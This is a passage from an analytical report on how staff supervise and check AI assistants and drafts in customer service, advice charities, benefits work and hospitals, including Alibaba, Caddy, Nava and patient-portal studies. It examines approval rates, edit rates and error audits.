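
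### Late escalation or harder customers

The drop of 0.93 points probably overstates the harm done by the agent and the late escalation. Some of these customers might have been just as angry if a person had handled their case, for example because the rules allowed no refund. The researchers matched customers' moods only at the first message. Every customer in the frustration group later showed frustration or doubt, whereas many of their matched counterparts presumably stayed calm.

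This objection doesn't apply to the overall drop of 0.41 points, because the experiment gave the agent to workers chosen at random. The agent did make customers less satisfied on average, but the experiment can't show how much of that harm earlier escalation would have prevented.

The paper's figures suggest that timing is only part of the explanation. Workers stepped in fairly early both on their own initiative and after technical alerts, and they put in similar effort afterwards. Yet ratings fell by 0.52 points when workers acted on their own initiative and hardly at all after technical alerts. A likely reason is that workers who acted on their own initiative often did so because they could see that a customer was getting annoyed. The researchers read some of these chats and found both technical and emotional problems. If customers were already annoyed, taking over early limits the damage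 but doesn't undo it.

The drop in repeat contacts after workers stepped in is also hard to interpret, because it may be due to chance or to workers choosing chats they knew how to resolve.

Alibaba could separate these explanations with two more tests. First, it could run the frustration algorithm on chats handled entirely by people without showing them the alerts, much as Penda hid its AI's alerts from clinicians. Researchers could then compare customers frustrated with a person to those frustrated with the agent. Second, to test timing, Alibaba could make the algorithm more sensitive in a random half of the agent's chats and compare all the chats in each half, not just the escalated ones. A more sensitive algorithm would also escalate more chats that the agent could have finished, so this test would need to measure workers' time as well as customers' ratings.

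### What workers have to gain

Pay might explain the low effort even if the workers did not feel helpless. Taobao's customer service workers are gig workers, according to Tuck School of Business, and people paid by the task have reason to avoid tasks that take a long time and pay little.

A flat fee for each finished chat would not explain the pattern very well, though. Chats with frustrated customers were long mainly because of the exchanges before the worker joined. After taking over, workers had 5.1 exchanges with frustrated customers and 5.5 with those who had technical problems, so both kinds of chat took similar amounts of work. A fee would explain the pattern better if it were lower for frustrated customers, or if workers expected these customers to keep them talking longer.

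A bonus for good ratings could have a stronger effect. A worker who takes over a chat with a customer the agent has already annoyed may expect a poor rating however hard she tries, and would do better to spend her time on another chat. In the chat logs, this would look the same as learned helplessness, but the remedy would be different. An employer could leave chats taken over from the agent out of workers' ratings, or pay extra for resolving them, and see whether effort rises. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the paper's co-authors, told Tuck School of Business that workers who take on frustrated customers should get additional training, incentives and recognition.

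### Better service for everyone else

The experiment's most encouraging result is that chats the AI agent took no part in improved when workers had the agent. Customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher, and the chats were about 2% shorter. Workers switched away from them slightly less often and spent six seconds less per chat attending to something else.

Six seconds per chat is consistent with the amount of time the agent could have saved. Workers handled or supervised about 45 chats a day, and the agent took part in only two or three of them. Six seconds on each of the others adds up to about four minutes a day. The agent could plausibly have freed that much time, because a chat normally takes about four minutes of a worker's active time and the agent did somewhat more than half of the talking in its chats.

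Because there were about 16 times as many of these other chats, the small improvement in them outweighed the larger drop in the agent's own. Across all chats, ratings rose by 0.06 points, though this could be chance. If Alibaba gave the agent more work and both effects stayed the same size, the agent would lower average ratings overall once it handled more than about 18% of chats. The benefit to other customers might grow as the agent freed more time, so 18% is only a rough guide.

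The improvement also depends on the same people doing both jobs. Wang and colleagues consider having some workers only supervise instead. These workers might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had upset and might gradually lose the skill to solve problems from start to finish. Lu doubts many people would want the job.

### How many conversations one person can watch

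Alibaba's workers had two or three AI chats a day, so they can rarely have had more than one to watch at a time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about workers who supervise several chats at once, the arrangement from which an employer would hope to save the most money.

Companies already sell software for supervising AI agents. Sanas (2026), which makes speech AI for call centres, launched Supervised AI in October. According to Foroudian (2026), in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*, one supervisor can watch up to four live calls and is alerted when a call needs attention. That limit is not evidence that a person can supervise four calls well. The supervisor can guide the AI privately, take over the call, and later hand it back, which Alibaba's workers could not do. Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* describes a similar product that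 lets supervisors view several conversations together and alerts them to payment disputes, emotional customers and possible rule breaches.

Whether one person can realistically supervise four conversations depends on how often the AI needs help. Workers at Alibaba handled about 40% of the exchanges in the agent's average chat, counting the chats they never joined. If each of four conversations needed the supervisor 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would need her at once 52% of the time. If each needed her only 10% of the time, this would fall to 5%. In written chat she could alternate between two customers, but on the phone one of them would have to wait.

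The 40% figure comes from a system more than two years old. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2024, so a current agent would probably need help less often and might sound less like a template. One supervisor could then cover more conversations, but the chats that still needed her would tend to be difficult, and she would have had less reason to follow them before the alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rarely have to intervene lose track of what a system is doing, which makes it harder to take over when they must.

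The closest supervision in recent research comes from medicine. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients by text chat before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each chat live over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger, became very distressed because of the AI or asked to stop, or if the conversation might lead to clinical harm.

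Nobody had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few chats, the true rate of such emergencies could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE could also have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop, because the physicians had instructions to correct any errors with the patient after the chat. This supervision protects patients well, but it takes at least as much of a physician's time as the conversation itself, so a call centre that used one supervisor per conversation would save no labour.

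At the other extreme, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coach whose conversations with patients nobody watches live. Patients use the coach between therapy sessions, and the paper draws on 350,000 of these conversations. A second language model monitors each conversation for signs that the patient needs human support. At lower levels of concern, the system checks how the patient is and offers resources. If it detects a serious risk, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist, who can also read the conversations and switch the coach off.

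The therapist's workload then depends on the number of alerts instead of the number of conversations, so one therapist can cover many patients. But she learns of a problem in time only if the second model detects it. A benefits helpline that copied this design would also need a monitor to check the AI's answers against the manual.

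## Pilots and deployments in advice charities, public services and firms

Citizens Advice has used people to do the checking that a second model does for the mental health coach. It is a network of 236 independent local charities in England, Wales and the Channel Islands that gives free advice on problems such as benefits, debt and housing. At first, a supervisor had to read and approve every answer from its live assistant, Caddy, before the adviser saw it.

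### How Caddy answers a question

Caddy grew out of a shortage of supervisors. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who worked out the legal issue and suggested what to do. As demand rose, supervisors fell behind and clients waited longer, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. It summarises a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson, head of innovation at the Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. Pearson's group built a prototype of Caddy in about four weeks. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit, then helped turn it into a tool for other offices.

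The adviser types the client's question into the chat program her office already uses. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, and a language model drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can add comments and give it a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser gets the answer and any comments, and explains the answer to the client in her own words. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser gets only the comments.

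The supervisor reads a draft instead of researching the question, so the design saves time only if most drafts are good. SCVO's *Building Caddy* describes an event where an audience member asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. Pearson called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard". The supervisor's check also helps with accreditation for immigration advice. Pearson holds that Caddy doesn't itself give advice, because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates everything it drafts.

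### What the trial measured

Stanford Law School describes a four-to-six-week pilot of Caddy in six local offices. The government's project page, *Caddy*, describes it as a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors passed 80% of the answers to advisers unrevised, and an answer took about four minutes to generate, check and return. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results come from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

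Supervisors can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, so an 80% approval rate is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and supervisors approve 765 of these and 35 of the 100 wrong ones. About 4% of the 800 answers that reach advisers are then wrong. If only 750 answers are right, and more lenient supervisors approve 712 of these and 88 of the 250 wrong ones, 800 answers again reach advisers, but 11% of them are wrong. The approval rate is therefore not enough to support the conclusion of Stanford Law School, which treats the 80% as a measure of accuracy, that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten.

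The 20% of answers that supervisors rejected are just as hard to interpret. Pearson's group found that weak answers came from vague questions and from gaps in the two sources, especially on specialist welfare and debt cases. A supervisor might have rejected an answer because it was incomplete or because it answered a question the client hadn't asked.

The published figures on time are inconsistent. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, which it calls a 50% drop, although those figures give 60%. Baker (2025), in *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, reports that the average length of a phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Calls can hardly average four minutes if advisers spend four minutes of each one waiting for Caddy, so perhaps many calls didn't involve a question to Caddy, or one of the accounts mixed up two measures.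 Four minutes is quick for a supervised answer, but US benefits staff told Nava PBC they could put callers on hold for only half that long.

Advisers' confidence is weak evidence that their advice was right, although they have good reason to feel more confident when a supervisor has approved their answer. Some of the gain may come from the supervisor rather than the AI. Citizens Advice could test this by comparing Caddy with supervisors who reply just as quickly without it.

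### From every answer to "when needed"

Advisers in the pilot had to wait for a supervisor even when a question was simple. Some wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and by March 2025 the team was exploring this for experienced advisers. The team also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review. If that worked, a chatbot might give the vetted answers directly to clients.

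At the time, however, supervisors still checked every AI answer. Stanford Law School lists this review among the project's ethical principles, and SCVO and Baker describe the same arrangement that month. According to UKAuthority, Andreas Varotsis of i.AI wrote on the unit's blog that the supervisor's check remained in use as Caddy spread.

By July 2026, i.AI described Caddy differently. *Building better frontline services* says the tool "routes responses for human checks when needed", and the wording was the same in September. The older project page, still online in July, described answers as "always reviewed", but it was probably out of date, since it also listed six offices when Caddy was already in more than 40.

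The description therefore changed at some point between spring 2025 and July 2026. Caddy most likely moved from second-person approval to selective review as it spread, because the team had planned to relax the check and a larger network would need many more supervisors. But "when needed" could also mean that an experienced adviser decides whether to ask, which would be an adviser check with a supervisor on call. It matters whether software or the adviser decides, because software can apply the same rule to every question but may miss an unusual case, and an adviser who knows the client may not realise that she has misunderstood the rule.

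The trial tested neither arrangement. A supervisor read every answer in the trial, yet i.AI reports the results on its page next to the new description. It also says that Caddy "doubled the confidence" advisers had, although the trial found that advisers were twice as likely to report confidence. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers. That figure measures how much advisers like the tool, so it doesn't show that the share of answers approved by supervisors has risen from 80%.

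Citizens Advice has strong reasons to want a lighter check. Its national phone service, Adviceline, answered 649,104 calls in 2024–25, or 26% of demand, according to its *85 years of the people’s champion* (2025). Most of the people who answer are volunteers. The time supervisors spend approving easy answers could go to difficult cases or to callers who never get through.

The trial didn't establish the error rates needed to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. For example, if an office gave 100 answers a day with 4% wrong, and dropping some reviews let it give 105 with 6% wrong, clients would get about 2.7 more right answers a day and 2.3 more wrong ones. That might be worthwhile if the errors were about opening hours, but not if they led people to miss the deadline for an appeal. More than 70 further offices were waiting for Caddy in July 2026, and i.AI hopes to reach all 250 or so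 in England and Wales.

Pearson's group has also built a chatbot that clients use directly. Sparky answers general questions about energy at any hour and passes complex queries from vulnerable users to an adviser. In Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), the group says it has discussed with the national charity how Sparky could contribute to a version of Caddy for clients. This would depart from another of Caddy's original principles, that clients always speak to a human. After pilots of its own public chatbot, the government also decided to offer the service to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app. In a survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Some users said it saved them a call to a department. If chatbots take the simple questions, a larger share of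 the questions advisers get will be difficult, and oversight provided "when needed" ought to happen more often.

### Debt advice letters

National Debtline, a UK helpline run by the charity Money Advice Trust, uses AI to help produce the letters that clients get after a call, which confirm the advice and list their next steps. Debt advice organisations have long heard that such letters are too long, complex and generic. The charity and a technology partner developed a model using call transcripts, client records and examples of good letters, so that each letter would reflect what the client and adviser had discussed.

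*Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) describes two pilots in which advisers tested an AI tool that produced over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes. That leaves up to 8%, or about 40 in 500, that needed more work or weren't usable.

Like Caddy's 80%, these figures measure how much staff changed the drafts. A letter that nobody changed may still contain a mistake that nobody noticed. The US physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies often sent faulty drafts unedited, or edited them but left the error in. Joseph's summary doesn't state who judged the letters to be ready, or whether anybody compared them with the calls afterwards.

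An adviser can check a letter about her own call more easily than an answer about an unfamiliar rule, because she knows what she told the client and nobody is waiting on the line. Joseph writes that staff must always review the letters for inaccuracies and assumptions. A plausible assumption could be hard to spot, such as a sentence telling the client to contact her landlord first when the adviser had told her to deal with her council tax first. The client may keep the letter for months and follow it step by step, so an error in it can do more harm than one in a passing remark on the phone. But letters are easier to audit than live answers, because a second person can compare them with the transcript at any time.

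In April 2026, the UK's Money Advice Liaison Group, which brings together organisations concerned with debt advice, and the AI firm Wyser published a framework for using AI safely in the sector. The government-backed Money and Pensions Service funded the research. According to Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026), the framework includes a three-level roadmap that gives the sector common terms for current and future uses of AI. The research concludes that organisations can't simply introduce AI that clients use without an adviser, because many clients are vulnerable, the cases are complex and the public doesn't fully trust the technology.

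Wyser's chief executive, Mark Pearce, sees the most value in cutting administration and in carefully designed self-service for suitable clients. Wyser has a commercial interest in the subject, but the caution about self-service is justified because no adviser would be there to check the answers. A shared vocabulary doesn't by itself make anyone better at noticing errors. The partners have since obtained funding for a second project, in which MALG aims to improve advisers' and clients' understanding and judgement of AI.

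### Nava's pilot and its 40%

Nava's chatbot for benefits staff has been tested in a randomised experiment and in a separate pilot in daily work. The 14-week pilot covered 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County, who could open the chatbot inside a web tool they already used for benefits. Chen and colleagues report that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each.

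That is one question a week. Even if all 61 caseworkers had access, the whole pilot produced only about 560 questions, and a few "super users" probably sent a large share of them. Use fell over time. It was higher at sites that deal with many clients quickly than at those that work with the same clients for months, and where managers kept encouraging staff and colleagues helped each other. Caseworkers who rarely use a tool get little practice in judging it, but they have few chances to pass on its mistakes.

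Users were divided on the chatbot. 40% would recommend it and about 29% were detractors, giving a Net Promoter Score (the first percentage minus the second) of 11. In the pilot, the chatbot seemed to make the rules less demanding for caseworkers to learn, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The most quoted figure, that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%, comes from the linked randomised experiment, not from the pilot. Chen and colleagues' summary doesn't set out the calculation, but the figure matches a relative increase. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the test questions right. A 40% increase on that is about 69%, close to the average of about 70% for the three groups with suggestions, weighted by their size. The gain is therefore about 20 percentage points.

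It also isn't an estimate for Nava's chatbot, because more than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a version that was at least 96% accurate, whereas Nava's chatbot scored 76% or 85%, depending on the form of the questions. With suggestions as accurate as Nava's, the gain would probably be between the 8 points measured with the weakest versions and the 24 points measured with the middle group, and nearer 24 if staff asked clear questions.

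These distinctions quickly get lost when others report the results. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the full evaluation, attributes the 40% to the experiment and the pilot together. It also states that the tool reduced learning costs, although Chen and colleagues had called that result inconclusive. A manager who read only the summary would think a field trial had shown that caseworkers gave clients better answers, but nobody measured whether they did.

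### Giving the tool to the expert

England's Department for Education tested AI assistants with its specialists rather than with the generalists they advise. The specialists work in a central team that writes guidance on carrying out policy and answers questions from regional officers. Over three months, staff from the department and the digital agency dxw built two assistants to help the specialists answer faster. The specialists first commented on the assistants' answers to old questions, then used an improved version on new ones for two weeks and kept diaries.

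dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* reports that the assistants were good at finding the relevant passages in long documents. They did worse when their documents covered many parts of a complex subject, and they couldn't handle questions that depended on local circumstances. The specialist therefore used the AI to look up the national rule and applied it to the local case herself. dxw describes the tool as a researcher for a human who still makes the decision.

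Caddy gives the draft to the supervisor because the trainee may not be able to judge it. The department's experiment removes the trainee from the process. The generalist asks the specialist, and only the specialist sees the AI's answer. This gives the check to the person best able to do it, but the specialist still has to handle every question, so it saves less labour than a tool that lets generalists answer for themselves.

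dxw's advice on when to use an assistant points to the same compromise. Users should know enough to recognise inaccurate answers, and the questions should take some time to answer, because an assistant saves nothing when staff can already recall the answer. The best user is thus somebody who could work out the answer but doesn't have it in her head. The team reports no accuracy figures, so its conclusions rest on the specialists' judgement over a short trial.

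### Assistants in large firms

Firms have given live assistants to far more staff than the charities have, and nearly all of them rely on the adviser to check the output. Morgan Stanley, a US bank, introduced an assistant in 2023 that lets its financial advisers search about 100,000 internal documents with an OpenAI model. A later tool takes notes at meetings if the client agrees, and drafts a follow-up email that the adviser can edit before sending. Before the search assistant's release, according to OpenAI, advisers and technical staff graded its answers for accuracy and coherence, and the bank then ran a set of test questions every day to catch answers that had got worse.

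Daily tests can catch faults that an adviser would miss, such as an answer that changes after somebody replaces a document. But they cover only the questions in the test set, and clients will ask others. Morgan Stanley's best-known result is that 98% of its adviser teams use the assistant. That contrasts sharply with Nava's pilot and suggests that advisers find the assistant helpful, but it doesn't show how often they pass on a mistake.

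Verizon, a US phone company, gave its 28,000 customer service representatives an assistant based on Google's Gemini models. The assistant draws on about 15,000 internal documents, and the representative decides what to tell the customer. In April 2025, Verizon told Reuters that sales by its service staff had risen by nearly 40% since the full launch, because shorter searches left more time for selling. Google has also said that the assistant can answer 95% of questions comprehensively. Neither figure shows whether the advice was accurate, since a comprehensive answer can be wrong, and a customer may buy a phone plan that the representative misdescribed and only discover the error on the first bill.

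DBS, a bank in Singapore, went further and published an accuracy figure. Its assistant transcribes calls, searches the bank's knowledge base while the customer is talking and suggests a solution to the service officer. In 2024, the bank said that the transcripts and solutions had been almost 100% accurate in a pilot, and that it expected the tool to shorten calls by up to a fifth. The accuracy figure means little unless readers know which questions it covers and who judged the answers. The remaining errors can also matter, because DBS receives about 250,000 queries a month and an error rate of 1% would mean 2,500 wrong suggestions.

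Some firms let AI answer customers without an adviser and later brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By its account, customers were as satisfied as with human agents and came back with the same problem 25% less often. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the chatbot but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

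In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, admitting that it had not properly considered the needs of the business.

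Klarna's problem was quality in a broad sense, and the Australian bank had misjudged how much work remained, so neither reversal proves that the AI gave more wrong answers than people had. But both firms had published favourable figures before they changed their minds. Klarna's figures included satisfaction and repeat contacts, and Alibaba's reply assistant also did no harm overall on those two measures.

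### Audited error rates

Operators can report well on how many staff use a tool, how often they edit a draft and how long a call takes, because their systems record these automatically. They also know about practical problems that experiments miss, such as Caddy's waiting times. But organisations choose what to publish, and they rarely announce a failed pilot. Measuring an error rate also requires somebody who knows the right answer and didn't take part in the original check.

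i.AI has done this for another project. For Medguard, a study of whether AI could find risky prescriptions in real health records, experts reviewed 277 cases. The AI detected every known prescribing problem, which on its own would make an impressive headline. But it also raised false alarms for 17% of patients, and in only 46.9% of cases did it identify all the relevant issues and recommend the right action. Its main weakness was in reasoning about the individual patient, not in medical knowledge. i.AI published these results on the same page as Caddy's approval rating.

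A similar audit of Caddy would take only 75 hours if specialists reviewed 300 answers at 15 minutes each. They could sample answers that reached advisers and judge each against the rules in force on the day it was given, without seeing what the supervisor had decided. If 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two and a half percentage points. Half the sample could be answers that a supervisor had checked and half answers that had gone straight to the adviser. Comparing the two error rates would be less precise, with a margin of about five points, but it would give Citizens Advice a first indication of whether the answers that need checking are being sent to supervisors.

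## What usage logs, interviews and surveys show about the work of checking

Software that drafts replies also records whether staff start from the draft and how long they take between opening a message and sending their answer. These logs rarely show whether the answer was right. Many of the published logs come from hospitals whose patients write to their doctors through a website. These doctors have more time for checking than an adviser on a call, because nobody is waiting on the line.

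### Drafts that nobody uses

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) is a study of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts, although changes to its instructions had raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

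The system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the 19.4% is a share of the messages that staff answered, they used only about four of every 100 drafts.

Drafts cut the time to reply by about 7%, even though staff took slightly more steps. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message, but cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Saving 20 seconds on four messages in 100 comes to 80 seconds, while glancing at the other 96 drafts for one second each would take 96 seconds. Drafting a reply only when somebody decides to answer would avoid most of this wasted time.

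Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, staff used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

### Less typing, more reading

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. They measured reading and writing separately. Each clinician saw the patient's message with a draft by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

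| How the clinician replied | Time before starting the reply | Time writing |
|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds |
| From the draft, with at least 10% overlap | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |
| From the draft, with less overlap | 54 seconds | 100 seconds |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading than with a blank page. Their total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds against 157. The changes in writing and reading time don't add up to the change in total time, probably because the figures are medians. Nineteen seconds is enough to read about 75 words once at a normal speed, but hardly enough to look anything up in the patient's record.

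More than half of the replies that clinicians based on drafts had little overlap with the draft. These replies took the longest to write, so clinicians can lose time both reading a poor draft and replacing it.

The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for messages that took longer to read anyway. Replies that started from a draft were also about 60% longer. The hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, which made many drafts less useful. Current models would probably write better drafts, which need less editing, but somebody still has to read them, and reading time falls only if the drafts get shorter or the clinician reads less carefully.

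### Editing that nobody observed

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (July 2026) reported that AI drafts could add to doctors' editing work, citing a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations with patients. The conference paper behind the report, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), modelled this editing instead of observing it. The hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages.

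The researchers used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their tests from the other 2,000. For each test message, they compared an AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written without it. A second AI model searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences with no match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and anything left over in the draft counted as text she would have to delete.

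Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what a good reply should cover, produced the best result. On 100 partly synthetic messages, its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score of 26%, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

A colleague's reply scored only 24% on the same test. Two clinicians can write quite different answers to the same message, so the method counts many acceptable differences as edits. A doctor might send a sound draft unchanged even if she would have worded it differently. The score also excludes the time she spends reading the draft.

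Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes the 26% saving to adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate. In the paper, however, 26% is the estimated saving compared with having no draft, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 25% without adaptation.

The drafts' omissions may matter more than this score. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small AI models without adaptation did so in 2%. Patient Care Online gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea who was taking medicine for acid reflux. The AI suggested a change of diet, whereas her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor editing that draft would find no wrong sentence to correct, and would have to think about the case herself to notice the missing question.

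### What a low edit rate can mean

Employers often use the share of drafts that staff change as a measure of quality. But staff may leave a draft alone because it is good or because they haven't read it properly. Suppose two teams each get 100 drafts, ten of them wrong. The first team edits eight wrong drafts and two right ones, and the second edits one wrong draft and nine right ones. Both teams edit 10% of their drafts, but the second is no more likely to edit a wrong draft than a right one.

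Some published rates count accepted and rejected suggestions together. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) covers 94,209 messages that crisis counsellors sent while using an AI assistant. The counsellors substantially edited the AI's suggestion in 27,778 cases. The other 70.5% includes both suggestions they barely changed and suggestions they rejected, so it is not an acceptance rate.

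An average can hide a similar split. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), security analysts received AI drafts of reports on 108 incidents. They kept at least 95% of the text in 59 reports and less than 75% in 28, with fewer in between. A 50% match meant the analyst had rewritten the report from scratch, because two reports on the same incident share many words. When analysts used part of a draft, their most common edit was to remove only the recommended action. That edit changes few words, but the recommended action may be the most important part of a letter to a customer.

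Estimates of overlap also depend on the score used. In the Dutch hospital's low-overlap group, the typical overlap was 58% on a second measure. The first measure usually gives very low scores when one text is much shorter than the other, so some clinicians who seemed to discard the draft may instead have cut it down to a few good sentences.

An employer can't tell good drafts from careless reading without knowing which drafts were wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, and the others averaged 0.69. Clinicians may have avoided bad drafts, or simple messages may have produced better drafts that were also easier to use. Some of the errors that were rarer in used drafts, such as the wrong name in the greeting, were easy to see. The counts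 are for drafts before editing, so they don't show how many errors reached patients.

An audit like the one suggested for Caddy could compare the drafts with the replies staff sent, to show how often staff corrected wrong drafts and how often they introduced errors into correct ones. Data on how long staff spent on each draft would help explain the results. Most people need about 14 seconds to read 54 words, so an adviser who sends a draft of that length after five seconds hasn't read it all. Neither a longer time nor an edit proves that she checked the draft, since the physicians who left errors in faulty drafts had still edited them.

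### Correcting forms and transcripts

Logs don't show why staff change a draft or ignore it. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a Chinese power company's call centre and interviewed 13 representatives at their desks, sometimes asking them to demonstrate a task. The centre's AI assistant transcribes calls and fills in the form that records each customer's request.

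The form often needed a lot of work. One team leader said she had to trim the AI's general template to the one or two sentences she wanted. "I might've done it faster by just typing it myself", she said. Staff also had to replace the AI's everyday language with the company's standard terms. Some corrections mattered more than others. For example, the system uses the customer's address to choose a power supply unit, and that choice affects who gets the job, so an unnoticed mistake could send the request to the wrong place.

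Representatives relied on the transcript when customers gave an address or ID number too quickly to write down. But it split up phone numbers, confused words that sound alike, and handled strong accents and Cantonese poorly. On calls longer than half an hour, it sometimes stopped after the first 10 or 15 minutes. When one representative's headset failed so that he could speak but not hear, he continued the call by reading the transcript. He called it a "lifeline", but he couldn't check it against what the customer was saying.

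Qin and colleagues' 13 interviews can't show how common these problems are. Three of the authors work for a power company, which may have made some staff more guarded. The team also had no usage logs to compare with what staff told them.

US caseworkers told Nava PBC that they used its chatbot because it was quick and gave them links and phone numbers to share with clients. They trusted it more than a general Google search because it showed its sources. As well as checking its answers, some used it to check their own knowledge of required documents before advising a client.

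Others needed the tool only once or twice a month and forgot it existed, or preferred each programme's own website. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters and agencies. Some caseworkers felt they already knew the answer, and a phone number or referral could be quicker. Skipping the chatbot may be sensible in such cases, because in the Los Angeles experiment wrong suggestions did the most harm on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. These reasons help explain the low use in Nava's pilot.

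### Speed targets and scores

A speed target can stop staff from checking AI drafts that save them typing. Suppose an adviser takes 30 seconds to read a customer's message and 90 to write a reply. With a draft, she spends 50 seconds reading and 70 writing, so the total is still two minutes. Her manager sees that she types less and cuts the target to 100 seconds. She will probably cut the 20 seconds from her reading, because an unfinished reply is obvious at once but nobody notices if she skims the draft.

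Seven current and former nurses on an advice line run by Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider, told The Markup that managers routinely criticise calls of over 15 minutes and that AI has rated their empathy and tone (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). One nurse held back from comforting a woman with a terminal cancer diagnosis because she feared being "disciplined for going off script". Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff and says that people oversee its tools. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract, and seven accounts can't show how common these pressures are. The accounts also concern monitoring more than AI suggestions, but a nurse who is afraid to leave a script has reason to follow a suggestion she doubts.

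The largest survey covers nearly 3,000 call-centre members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union. CWA ran it in 2023 with Cornell and McMaster universities. Salaam reports in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that most respondents said automated feedback made their work more stressful. Greater use of AI was associated with faster work, more monitoring and lower job satisfaction. But tools that helped agents find product and customer information, the tools most similar to a live assistant, were associated with higher satisfaction.

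Union members who dislike AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. CWA's *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, a title unlikely to attract workers who like AI, invited telecommunications workers to take an online survey by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell and Sean O'Brady of McMaster. This possible bias makes the favourable result for information tools more convincing, though it doesn't show that the tools' answers were accurate.

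Salaam, a CWA officer, also reports that automated scripts often recommend solutions that break company policy, and that agents can face discipline for following them. If the employer also scores agents on how closely they follow the script, they risk a low score for ignoring it. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* found that workers could judge AI feedback for themselves when employers used it only for coaching, but that this was harder when the feedback counted towards performance evaluations. An earlier survey-based report, Doellgast and O'Brady's *Making call center jobs better* (2020), likewise linked lower stress to control over how to talk to customers and to monitoring that helps staff improve instead of punishing them.

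*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 UK call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% said their employer recorded them constantly, typically with software that analyses the mood of the call. The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight centres, who said the resulting scores could change the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The researchers do not report how they recruited survey respondents, and union representatives may hear more from unhappy workers than satisfied ones.

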